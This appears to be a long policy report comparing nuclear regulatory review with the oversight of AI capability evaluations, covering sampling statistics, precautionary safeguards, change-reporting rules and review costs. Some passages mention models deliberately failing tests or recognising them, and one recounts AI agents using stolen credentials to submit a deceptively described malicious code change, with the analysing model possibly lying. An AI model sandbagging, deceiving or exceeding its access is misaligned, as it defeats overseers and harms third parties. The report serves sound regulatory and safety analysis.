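A developer can simplify the argument further by testing one necessary step. Suppose every route through the practice network requires the model to take over an administrator's account. The developer completes all the earlier steps for the model and lets it attempt the takeover 59 times. If every attempt fails, the whole attack should also succeed less than 5% of the time, because an attack cannot succeed more often than a step it depends on. These runs are short and cheap. The reviewer mainly has to check that no route avoids the step and that the model received a fair starting position.

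### What 59 clean runs leave out

Both statements cover only sampling error. They assume that the pipeline works as described, and 59 more runs of a faulty pipeline would repeat the fault.

Suppose the highest of 59 calculated temperatures is 2,050 °F, but the code leaves out a source of heat that adds 200 °F. The corresponding real temperature would be 2,250 °F, above the limit. The 95% figure does not account for this error, because every run contains the same omission. The 59 results will also be too close together if the applicant chose input ranges that are too narrow.

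The AI result has the same weakness. If the scorer misses 20% of successes, 59 recorded failures show only that the true rate is below 6.2%. If a better scaffold would also multiply the success rate by 1.5, the limit rises to 9.3%, above the threshold. A scorer that never recognises a success would record 59 failures whatever the model did.

An applicant can also invalidate the statistics by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. Suppose exactly 95% of outcomes are within the limit. One set of 59 runs then has a 4.8% chance of passing, but the best of five sets has a 22% chance. The applicant should therefore fix the number of runs and the random seed (the number that determines the random draws) in advance, and report every set.

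### Simpler models of Yucca Mountain

A simpler model can support a complex one without replacing it. The DOE's assessment of Yucca Mountain was too complex for most outsiders to follow, but two other organisations had assessed the same repository with their own tools. The NRC used its TPA code. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which began its assessments in 1989, built a model called IMARC (Integrated Multiple Assumptions and Release Code).

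IMARC uses a limited set of alternative assumptions, such as a wetter or drier climate, and gives each a probability. The assumption that causes a high radiation dose is therefore easier to identify than in a model that draws hundreds of inputs at random.

Swift and van Luik (2007), in *Making the Postclosure Safety Case for the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository*, argue that understanding why the DOE, NRC and EPRI results differ strongly reinforces the DOE's assessment. They helped prepare the DOE's case, so they had a reason to value this support. But their argument is sound, because a team that can trace a difference to a particular assumption has shown that it understands both models. If the results had matched, nobody would have needed to look for such an explanation.

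EPRI also had an interest in the outcome, since power companies fund it and wanted somewhere to send their waste. In 2007, it commissioned an independent review of the IMARC model, published as the *International Review Team Report*. EPRI changed only the formatting and added a foreword, which makes the report more credible. However, the reviewers judged the model against EPRI's own goals, which may differ from a regulator's needs.

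The DOE's 2008 licence application also included a simplified version of its own assessment and a "performance margin analysis", which replaced cautious assumptions with more realistic ones to check that the original ones were cautious for the store as a whole.

The NRC still had to review the DOE's full assessment. The other models made it less likely that a programming mistake in one code explained the low calculated doses. They gave less protection against gaps in the data, because all three organisations used much of the same data.

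### A floor under banks' own models

Bank regulators use a simple limit to restrain complex models. Large banks may calculate the riskiness of their loans with their own models, and the result determines how much capital they must hold against losses. These models produced very different results for similar loans. In response, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, agreed on an "output floor" in December 2017. When a bank uses its own models, its total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

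Each country introduces the floor through its own laws. In the European Union, it began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom plans to phase it in from January 2027.

An AI regulator could set a similar floor based on results from a public scaffold. If outsiders measured 12% with that scaffold, the developer's result would count as at least 8.7% (72.5% of the outsiders' figure), even if its own pipeline produced a lower one. The regulator would not have to find out why the developer's figure was lower. But a floor also penalises a developer whose lower figure is correct, and it does nothing if the public scaffold is poor.

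### Treating the threshold as crossed

A developer can assume the worst case, that its AI model has already crossed the capability threshold, and apply the safeguards its policy requires. It then no longer has to prove that its 4% figure is right.

OpenAI has done this at least twice. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level its policy sets for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with a coding model, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. This was the first launch it had treated as High in that field.

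Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Under a precautionary designation, the developer has to prove that its safeguards work. In the invented example, it would have to show that its filters block requests for help with intrusion, that users cannot get around them, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters. It would no longer have to show that the model rarely succeeds at intrusion.

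This may not be easier to review. OpenAI reported that UK AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses after testing its safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT agent. The zero-success calculation is also much weaker here. If a filter blocks all 59 harmful requests in a random sample, it probably blocks at least 95% of similar ones. But attackers don't choose their requests at random, and they can try thousands of wordings until one works.

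The designation does not help when the safeguards cannot work. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it without the developer's filters. Filters on a public product also do not reduce risks from the developer's own use of the model. In these cases, treating the threshold as crossed may require the developer to withhold the model or restrict its own staff's use of it.

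The choice also affects ordinary users, because a filter that blocks intrusion will refuse some legitimate requests from people who test their own company's security. A developer may accept this for a while and then return with better evidence that the model is below the threshold.

### When a simple argument misleads

Critics of bounding analysis point out that it is not always obvious which value is unfavourable. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, for example, the tighter borehole sounded safer but could increase releases. The unfavourable setting can be just as unclear in AI evaluations. Allowing a model more text per attempt usually improves its performance, but may lead to output that strays from the task. Removing a model's safety training stops refusals but may damage some of its skills.

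A developer can deal with this by testing each setting both ways and keeping the higher success rate. The settings may interact, so it has to test them in combination, and seven settings with two values each give 128 combinations. Testing every combination is practical only for the two or three settings that matter most. The precautionary designation avoids the problem because it makes an assumption about the result, not the settings.

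Combining several cautious assumptions can also hide what matters. The NRC acknowledged that Appendix K did not accurately describe what would happen in an accident, and that relying on it could lead to worse operating procedures. Its pessimistic cooling calculations could even increase another risk, because they limited how fuel designers could distribute power in the core, which made it harder to reduce the number of neutrons striking the reactor vessel's wall. Neutrons make the steel brittle, and a brittle vessel is more likely to crack if cold water suddenly enters it.

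Caution can make an AI evaluation equally uninformative. If a reviewer doubles the result once for each of the seven links to allow for error, the 4% becomes 512%, which is impossible and doesn't help with the decision. Reviewers likewise can't tell from a model's "High" designation how close it is to "Critical", OpenAI's next level. Keeping a best estimate alongside the cautious figure remedies both problems. A developer that applies precautionary safeguards should therefore continue to measure capability, even though the model's release no longer depends on the result.

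The most serious objection is that cautious assumptions prove little when other errors understate the risk. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues could not say whether WASH-1400 was cautious overall.

The NRC later solved a similar problem with Appendix K. Many approved models used the Dougall-Rohsenow formula to calculate how much heat flows from very hot fuel into the surrounding steam and water. Research showed that under some conditions the formula overestimated the cooling, which lowered the calculated temperature. But comparison with the NRC's own realistic codes showed that the companies' models still overestimated the temperature overall. According to the Federal Register, the agency let companies keep the formula in models it had already approved, unless later changes to a model reduce its calculated temperature by 50 °F or more.

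The NRC could weigh the errors against each other because, unlike Lewis and colleagues, it had a second calculation of the complete result. For an AI scorer that makes errors in both directions, the equivalent is to have people grade a sample of runs.

### Choosing by the margin to the threshold

The reviewer can decide how much analysis to demand by comparing both the reported result and an unfavourable estimate with the threshold. The unfavourable estimate is the upper end of the statistical range multiplied by the largest plausible error in each link that matters. The NRC applies a similar test to reactor calculations, where its staff guide requires the combined uncertainty to be smaller than the design margin.

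Correcting the invented 4% for the scorer, the broken runs and the scaffold gives a range that goes up to 11%. The unfavourable estimate is therefore 11%, so the developer cannot use a simple argument to show that its model is below 8%.

If the model instead never succeeds in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.3%. This rises to only about 5.9% after the reviewer corrects for the scorer and the broken runs and allows for a scaffold as powerful as Naptime, which multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by about 14.

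| Position of the two figures | Invented example | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Both below the threshold | No successes in 1,000 runs; unfavourable estimate 5.9% | The simple argument, with evidence that the unfavourable values are unfavourable enough |
| Threshold lies between them | 4% reported; unfavourable estimate 11% | Precautionary safeguards, or a full audit of the links that decide the result |
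| Both above the threshold | 10% reported | The safeguards; an audit of the capability result is unnecessary |

The first row applies only if the reviewer can bound every error. The reviewer can't do this if the model may be failing on purpose, because zero successes multiplied by any safety factor is still zero. The reviewer should therefore use the second row unless the developer can rule out deliberate failure.

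In the second row, the choice between safeguards and a full audit depends mainly on whether the developer already has safeguards that outsiders have tested. If it does, applying them is usually quicker than settling whether the true rate is 4% or 11%. If it doesn't, or if it plans to publish the model's weights, the reviewer should insist on the full audit. A developer that refuses both has not shown that its model is safe to release.

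## Stating the finding and handling later changes

A review ends with a finding about a claim, such as "this model's success rate at network intrusion is below 8%". The reviewer can accept the claim, accept it within stated limits, reject it, or find that the evidence does not settle it. Financial auditors similarly issue a clean opinion, a qualified one, an adverse one, or a disclaimer, which means they could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

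| Finding | When it would fit the invented example | What the reviewer should record |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | No successes in 1,000 runs, and no plausible error, including deliberate failure, brings the rate to 8% | The model version and pipeline that the finding covers |
| Accepted within limits | The same result, but the model had no web search during the test | That the finding covers release without web search only |
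| Rejected | A corrected scorer raises the rate from 4% to 12% | The error and its effect |
| Not decidable | The developer reports 4%, and the unfavourable estimate is 11% | The missing evidence, and what result would settle the question |

A limit is useful only if somebody can enforce it. A developer can release its model without web search, but if its largest test network had 20 machines, it cannot stop attackers from targeting larger ones. Limits also cannot replace missing evidence. If the reviewer does not know whether the scorer works, adding caveats does not make the 4% figure acceptable.

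### Who bears the burden when the evidence is undecided

Under a licensing regime, the applicant bears the burden of proof. If the NRC cannot tell whether a calculation is sound, the plant does not get its licence. The burden stays with the company after the plant opens. If the company's cooling calculations do not meet the requirements of the emergency cooling rule in the eCFR, the NRC may restrict the reactor's operation without first showing that the reactor is dangerous.

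Under the EU AI Act, a provider must evaluate its model, but if the Commission cannot decide whether the 4% is right, the Commission has to take the next step. It needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can demand that the provider reduce a risk, and an open question may not amount to one. The Commission might find it easier to argue that a provider with unusable evidence has failed in its duty to evaluate, because it would then have to prove a fault in the evaluation rather than a danger in the model.

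Under a voluntary arrangement, nobody bears a legal burden, and the developer can release the model whatever the reviewer finds. The reviewer can still decide how to treat missing evidence in its public statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as they do under financial auditing standards. They also recommend a fair way to arbitrate disputes.

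If the developer will not explain why it excluded 50 of its 1,050 runs, the reviewer could count all 50 as successes, which gives a success rate of 8.6%, and report that the claim fails on that assumption. This figure is a worst case, not an estimate of the true rate, but reporting it gives the developer a reason to explain the exclusions. Counting the runs this way would be unfair if the developer had a good reason to withhold the logs, such as a working attack on real software in them, so the reviewer should first offer to read them on the developer's premises.

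### How the NRC approves a method

A company can ask the NRC to approve a method of analysis before applying it to a particular plant. The company describes the method in a "topical report", and later licence applications can refer to the approved version. NRC staff then check that each application meets the conditions of the approval, and review the inputs and results.

NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, submitted such a report on 10 January 2017. It covers accidents, such as a steam line break or a loss of electrical power, in which the reactor does not lose its coolant through a broken pipe inside the plant's containment. The calculations use NRELAP5, NuScale's modified version of an established reactor code. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* gives the early dates. The NRC accepted the report for review in April 2017.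 NuScale submitted Revision 1 that August to provide a public version and remove confidential information it had failed to mark. It submitted Revision 2 in November 2019.

The NRC's outside advisers discussed the staff's evaluation at a meeting on 5 and 6 March 2020, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation Report for Topical Report TR-0516-49416, Revision 2* (2020). That was more than three years after the first submission.

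The staff approved the method but none of the example inputs or results in the report. They had asked NuScale written questions, audited its supporting files and inspected how it developed its software. They did not require a calculation for every point. For example, NuScale had not tested how a hotter reactor pool would affect one type of accident, but the staff agreed that assuming a hot pool was generally cautious, because hot water removes less heat.

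The approval came with six conditions. The right-hand column suggests what an AI regulator might write.

| Condition on NuScale's method | Possible condition on an AI evaluation method |
|---|---|
| Use only version 1.4 of the code with Revision 2 of the plant model, unless the NRC has approved a process for changing them | Use only the named versions of the scorer and practice network |
| Use it only for the listed events, and only while water covers the top of the riser (the channel above the core) | Use it only for the listed kinds of intrusion, and only for runs no longer than those used to test the scorer |
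| For a different design, check again that the method can leave out certain heat-transfer corrections | For a model with a new kind of memory, measure the scorer's errors again |
| Get separate approval for assumptions about electrical power, equipment failures and operators' actions | Get separate approval for the elicitation of each model |
| Get specific approval before relying on certain steam valves that do not meet safety-grade standards | Get specific approval before relying on an AI tool to read transcripts |
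| If the companion method for loss-of-coolant accidents changes, assess the effect on this one | If a shared scaffold changes, assess the effect on every evaluation that uses it |

The conditions soon mattered, because NuScale kept changing both the method and the reactor. It sent the NRC Revision 3 in May 2020 (NuScale, 2020). Revision 4 let applicants use cautious fixed values in the radiation analysis but left each applicant to justify the values it chose. In June 2024, NRC staff complained that Revision 4 still contained many figures and descriptions that applied to the older NPM-160 reactor, not the newer NPM-20. NuScale answered that they were meant as typical descriptions. The approved version of Revision 5 appears in NRC's *Staff -A Verification Form 896 for NuScale Topical Report TR-0516-49416-P-A* (2025), released in May 2025, more than eight years after the original submission.

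Under the NRC's staff guide, reviewers of a revised method can examine only the new material if nothing in it invalidates the earlier approval, including the range of conditions for which the method is valid. Otherwise they must review the whole method.

### Could an approved AI method outlast a model?

An approved AI evaluation method would specify how the developer chooses tasks, the minimum elicitation effort, the scorer and its measured error rates, the statistical analysis, and the rule for comparing the result with the threshold. For each new model, the developer would submit the model version, the elicitation it did, the run records and the result. The reviewer would not need to reconsider, for example, whether a success rate averaged over ten tasks is an acceptable measure.

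A review as long as NuScale's would be useless if the method became obsolete before the review ended. But the method's definition of success, handling of cheating, statistics and record format should last through several generations of models, because they depend little on which model is being tested. The scorer can last too, if the developer retests it on each new model's output.

Tasks and elicitation methods will probably become outdated. Models can outgrow a set of tasks. For example, METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Tasks can also leak into training data. If an approval fixed the scaffold, the developer could keep reporting a misleadingly low score after better scaffolds appeared. The approval should instead require the developer to compare its scaffold with the best public one each time it runs the evaluation.

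A new model can also undermine the whole method if it recognises the test and deliberately fails. A regulator that approves a method should therefore still require some checks on every model, and should reopen the approval if a check fails.

### The 50°F rule

Every finding refers to a frozen version of the pipeline, but companies go on finding errors and improving their tools. For emergency cooling calculations, 10 CFR 50.46 sets out what they must then do. The company has to estimate how each change or error affects the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel in the accident that sets the limit. According to the eCFR, its duties then depend on the size of the effect:

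- The company must report any change or error that affects the temperature at least once a year.
- If one change moves the temperature by more than 50 °F, or the absolute sizes of several changes add up to more than 50 °F, the company must report within 30 days. It must also propose a schedule for a new analysis or for other action needed to show compliance.
- If the corrected result no longer meets the acceptance criteria, such as the 2,200 °F limit, the company must report that as an event in its own right and propose immediate steps.

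Suppose a company has calculated a peak of 2,100 °F. It finds that its code left out a small source of heat, and including it raises the peak by 30 °F. The company then corrects a value for friction in a pipe, which lowers the peak by 25 °F. The peak is now 2,105 °F, a net change of only 5 °F. But under the rule, the two changes count as 30 + 25 = 55 °F, and the company has 30 days to report.

The regulation gives no reason why the two changes cannot cancel, but there are two good ones. Both figures are estimates, and if the real effects were +45 °F and −10 °F, the temperature would have risen by 35 °F. Allowing offsets would also give a company that had found an error of +30 °F a reason to look only for corrections that lower the temperature.

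Unlike the temperature, the total also measures how far the calculation has moved from the one the NRC accepted. A code with two errors in opposite directions is less trustworthy than a code with none, even if both give the same answer.

The rule has weaknesses. It applies the same 50 °F threshold to a plant at 2,150 °F as to one at 1,600 °F, which has much more margin. A company that searches hard for errors will also reach the threshold sooner than one that does not look.

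Holders of an approved reactor design must report changes and errors to the companies that rely on the design as well as to the NRC. Maintainers of AI benchmarks and scaffolds should have a similar duty, because several developers may use the same one. If a maintainer finds a fault and tells only one developer, the others will keep citing wrong results.

### Departing from an approved method

A second rule, 10 CFR 50.59, covers a plant's safety analyses more generally. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a company may change its plant or procedures without asking the NRC first, unless the change meets one of eight criteria. One criterion is a departure from a method of evaluation described in the plant's safety report. A company departs from the method in either of two ways:

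- It changes an element of the method, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same".
- It switches to another method, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

The company must keep a written evaluation that explains why the change did not need approval, and send a summary to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least every two years.

Under this test, whether a change needs approval depends on its direction. In the invented example, a new scorer that raised the measured rate from 4% to 4.5% would give a more cautious result, so the developer could adopt it and keep a record. A scorer that lowered the rate to 3% would make the model look safer, so the developer would need approval first. The 50°F rule adds a check on changes that this test allows without approval, because it counts movement in both directions.

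Neither provision had changed by July 2026. Section 50.46 was last amended in 2007 and 50.59 in December 2024, before the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations. But in June 2026 the NRC (2026) issued guidance that accepts a risk-based alternative to the 50.59 criteria, meant for plants licensed under a newer, risk-based method.

The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would go further by letting companies use calculated risk figures to show that a change makes accidents only minimally more likely, if at all. Companies could also change their methods without prior review if they had an acceptable programme to check their models and estimate the uncertainty. POWER describes this as a move from reviewing each model to reviewing the process by which a company shows that its models are credible. The NRC argues that the present rule can force a company to seek a licence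 amendment just to use a better tool. The proposal's summary lists no change to the 50°F rule, but it does cover new fuels and their behaviour, so anyone who relies on the 50°F rule should check the final text.

Approving a developer's process would suit AI evaluations in one respect, since no regulator could approve every new scaffold before it became outdated. But AI developers have a much shorter record of checking their evaluations than reactor companies do of checking their codes. A regulator that approved a process should still test some of the results, or it could end up checking only paperwork, as the auditors of military safety cases did.

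### A running total for AI evaluations

A regulator could apply the 50°F rule to the invented example by adding up the absolute changes in the success rate. It could, for example, require a report within 30 days once the total exceeds one percentage point, a quarter of the four-point margin between 4% and the 8% threshold.

| Update | Shift (points) | New rate | Net change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
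| Better scaffold | +0.6 | 4.6% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Scorer stops accepting runs with cheating | −0.5 | 4.1% | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Further training of the model | +0.3 | 4.4% | +0.4 | 1.4 |

The second update triggers the report, even though the rate has hardly changed. The first two shifts should not be treated as cancelling each other out, because they may not occur together again. If the next model does not cheat, correcting the scorer will not change its rate, but the better scaffold may still add 0.6 points or more.

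A limit of one percentage point is fairly tight. METR's modelling fix of March 2026 lowered some results by up to 20%, and a fall of that size from 4% would be 0.8 points. As with reactors, the regulator would also need a separate trigger for any update that raises the rate, or the unfavourable estimate, above the threshold.

Chance makes this harder than it is for reactors. A reactor company can run the old and new versions of its code on the same inputs and attribute the difference to the change. If a developer makes 1,000 runs before an update and 1,000 after it, the difference between two rates near 4% has a standard error of

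√(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.88 percentage points.

Even if the update had no effect, the two measured rates would differ by about 0.7 points on average. Because the total adds the size of each change, whether up or down, these chance differences would accumulate, and two such updates would trigger a report more often than not. To measure a shift to within half a point with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 11,800 runs of each version.

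The developer can avoid this problem when it changes the scorer, the statistics or the rule for excluding runs, because it can apply the old and new versions to the same stored logs. The shift of −0.5 points in the table would then be exact for those runs, whereas the other two shifts could be due to chance. The running total should therefore include only changes that the developer can apply to stored logs.

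A new scaffold or further training should trigger a new set of runs, whatever the developer expects to find. About 740 runs of each version would measure the shift to within two points, which is enough to detect a serious change but not a small one.

The EU's code of practice has no such number. Developers that sign it agree to update their Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they also agree to provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A developer could judge each of the three updates in the table immaterial and report none of them until the six months were up. A running total would prevent this. A regulator needs both the running total and the code's rules, because the code also covers events that do not appear in a success rate, such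 as a serious incident or a new way of using the model.

### When a finding should lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on, and that a finding automatically lose its status when an important assumption fails. A certificate might specify the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model to users. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Certificates could also expire after a fixed time.

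Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of review to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and would examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model that users reach through an API. They also warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. The one-point total is one possible answer for a single evaluation, but a regulator would have to set the number for each threshold.

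In the invented example, a finding that the model is below 8% could lapse when any of these things happens:

- The developer trains the model further or gives users a tool that the test left out.
- Corrections to the stored results add up to more than one percentage point.
- A public scaffold achieves a higher success rate on the same tasks than the developer's did.
- Somebody shows that the model recognises the practice network as a test.
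- Six months pass without a new check.

The developer would have to report the first two, because outsiders may not be able to see them. Other researchers may discover the third or fourth before the developer does, so the regulator needs a way to receive their evidence.

When a finding lapses, the claim becomes undecided again, not rejected, and the legal regime determines what happens next. A licensing authority could restrict the model until the developer supplied new evidence. Under the AI Act, the model would stay on the market while the Commission investigated, and the developer could choose to apply the safeguards for a model above the threshold in the meantime.

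## Staff, time and money

A regulator that wants to check every new model and recheck each one every six months needs enough staff. Nuclear reviews show how much work a deep review can take. There is far less to review in an AI evaluation than in a reactor or a nuclear waste store, but developers release new models every few months and the public bodies that test them are small.

### What the Yucca Mountain review took

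The DOE's application of June 2008 was 8,600 pages long. According to AIP, the NRC was expected at the time to need three to four years to review it. The NRC's staff took six and a half years to finish their safety report, including a halt of about two years before the court order of August 2013.

Public cost data for the Yucca Mountain review are most complete for its last stage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Resource Estimates for Yucca Mountain Project Activities* estimated that completing the safety report would take 12 months and $8.3 million. According to RadWaste Monitor, the report ended up costing nearly $8.4 million, and a groundwater supplement to the environmental study cost another $1.6 million. These sums exclude the NRC's work before the review was halted, including two decades of preparation and most of the technical review.

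The NRC's budget request for fiscal 2019 gives a better idea of the staff needed. The agency asked for almost $48 million and 124 full-time workers to resume the licensing process, Exchange Monitor reported. Congress did not provide the money, so these figures are the agency's estimate for one year, not actual spending. The request comes to about $387,000 per worker, which presumably includes contractors and other costs besides salaries.

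The NRC also paid for the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, which had helped build the NRC's TPA code. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor in Texas, has run the centre since 1987. The table gives the value of the institute's contracts. The figures come from SAM Daily's *Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* (2002), the institute's announcements from 2007, 2012 and 2018 (the last titled *NRC renews SwRI contract to operate Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*), and the contract database Federal Compass (*Enterprise Wide Contract for the Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste*).

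| Contract awarded | Value | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $86.2 million | About 5 years | $17 million |
| 2007 | $123 million | 5 years | $25 million |
| 2012 | Almost $76 million | 5 years | $15 million |
| 2018 | Up to $52 million | Up to 5 years | $10 million |
| 2023 | Up to $10.6 million | 3 years | $3.5 million |

The NRC may have spent less than these amounts, and at least the 2012 and 2018 contracts also covered waste storage and transport.

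Electricity companies paid for much of this through the Nuclear Waste Fund. Their fees brought in $750 million to $800 million a year, according to a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. But the government could spend the money only when Congress appropriated it each year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. After 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could spend only what remained from earlier years. Its *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025) records $13.3 million spent between August 2013 and May 2025, with $209,094 left. An AI regulator that charges developers a fee could have the same problem if it needs a yearly vote to spend the proceeds.

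Rebuilding a review team is slow. *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2017), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dismantled their Yucca Mountain teams after 2010 and gave up a hearing facility built for the case. The NRC estimated in 2014 that resuming and completing the hearings could take up to five years. Seventeen parties outside the federal government had joined the hearings, and the judges had at first accepted about 300 objections. Former DOE witnesses told GAO that a new expert would generally need at least a year to prepare, about twice as long as they themselves would.

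### Reactor reviews and the new deadlines

Companies that want approval for a reactor design pay the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the hour for its review. The NRC accepted the application for NuScale's first design for review in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020. NuScale said that the first of the review's six phases took NRC staff about 115,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of work for one person. At the NRC's rate at the time, about $270 an hour, that phase would have cost about $31 million. NuScale estimated that it spent more than two million hours and $500 million of its own on the effort, part of which the US Department of Energy covered with taxpayers' money.

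Britain has a similar process, the generic design assessment, in which regulators examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The assessment of the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000 ran from January 2017 to February 2022. The companies behind the design paid the regulators' costs.

In May 2025 the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to enforce that deadline by capping the hourly fees it can collect. Supporters of faster reviews argue that slow ones make nuclear power more expensive without making it safer. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had originally scheduled. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticised the review as rushed.

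A short deadline leaves time for independent analysis only if the regulator has its tools ready. The NRC reviewed NuScale's second design in about 22 months, having already studied the first. The AP600 review took from 1992 to 1999, and the NRC ran its own experiments during that time. An 18-month limit would have ruled out much of that work unless the NRC had started it before the application. The fee cap could also discourage optional checks, because the NRC could not bill for them after reaching the cap.

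Staying ready to review applications costs money even when nobody has applied. Taylor planned to spend $6.6 million a year on research into how heat and water behave in reactors. He wanted stable funding and interesting work for the researchers because he did not expect good people to stay if they only maintained old software. The NRC had recruited four engineers in four months to begin replacing skills that its contractors had built up over 20 years.

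### The public bodies that review AI

The AI bodies are small by comparison. In 2025 UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI. All three may have grown since then.

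At the NRC's planned cost per worker, $10 million would pay for about 26 people, and the NRC wanted nearly five times as many for a single waste store. UK AISI is much better funded, but its staff also do research and test safeguards. The AI Office also has to supervise copyright duties, write guidance and answer companies' questions. None of the three could give every important evaluation the attention the NRC gave to Yucca Mountain.

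### How long outside reviewers have had

Recent outside reviews of OpenAI have been brief. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years of work, which would cost about $774,000 at the NRC's planned rate. The team has to cover training, evaluations and internal use of the models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. It also reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on access could prevent a definitive finding.

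Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and has not announced how many people it will send. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had even less time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, roughly a fifth of the 1,300 or so they had by the end. The larger set covered most of the relevant activity, and they revised their report substantially.

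Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts contained several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 100 words a minute would need about 100 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that had initially interfered with the analysis.

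The AI agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote more than a thousand pages, often without highlighting what mattered most. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, described their output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

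Some of the errors may have favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, lied in its analysis, although the investigators found no case of this.

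METR still thinks it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, and it stands by its main conclusions. Standing by them seems reasonable for findings the investigators could check against the message board, such as the number of agents involved. METR's account of what the agents were trying to do depends more on summaries that nobody fully verified.

### A budget for the invented example

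The cost of reviewing the intrusion test depends on the price of a run and of staff time. The NRC's staff figure of $387,000 a year is about $1,760 a day over 220 working days, rounded up to $1,800 in the budget.

The price of a run varies far more. The programming tests by Bjarnason and colleagues used about 426,000 tokens per run, which comes to about $2 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. METR's $400,000 paid for the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts, or roughly $300 each. That was the cost of reading the runs, but it is a usable stand-in for the cost of producing a long one, since both require a model to process millions of tokens. The table uses both prices, and its staff days are assumptions.

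| Review | Staff days | Staff cost | Computing at $2 a run | Computing at $300 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 20 | $36,000 | None | None |
| Audit of 59 records | 30 | $54,000 | None | None |
| Rerun of 65 attempts | 50 | $90,000 | $130 | $19,500 |
| Rerun of 1,000 attempts | 60 | $108,000 | $2,000 | $300,000 |

Two people spend ten days each on the document review. For the audit, two people each read 59 transcripts of 10,000 words. At 100 words a minute, this takes each person about 13 days. They spend the other four days choosing the sample and comparing their verdicts. In both reruns, staff spend most of their time getting the developer's scaffold, network and scorer to work on the regulator's computers. This takes about as long for 65 attempts as for 1,000.

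Staff time costs more than computing in every case except the full rerun with expensive runs. Computing becomes the larger cost at $108 a run for the full rerun and at nearly $1,400 a run for the small rerun. Charging staff time at $318 an hour, the NRC's fee in 2025, would raise staff costs by about a third and make computing a smaller share of the total.

A full rerun is also poor value. It gives a more precise estimate of the success rate, but it repeats any fault in the pipeline. The document review, the audit and the small rerun together take 100 staff days and cost between $180,000 and $200,000. They can detect an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow, a scorer that often makes mistakes, and a true success rate of 12% when the reported rate is 4%.

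None of them deals with weak elicitation. If two engineers each spend 60 days trying to build a better scaffold and test it with 200 runs, their time costs $216,000 and the runs cost between $400 and $60,000. This item has the highest staff cost, but the regulator should still consider it before a full rerun, because elicitation and the scaffold were the links with the greatest unknown effect on the result.

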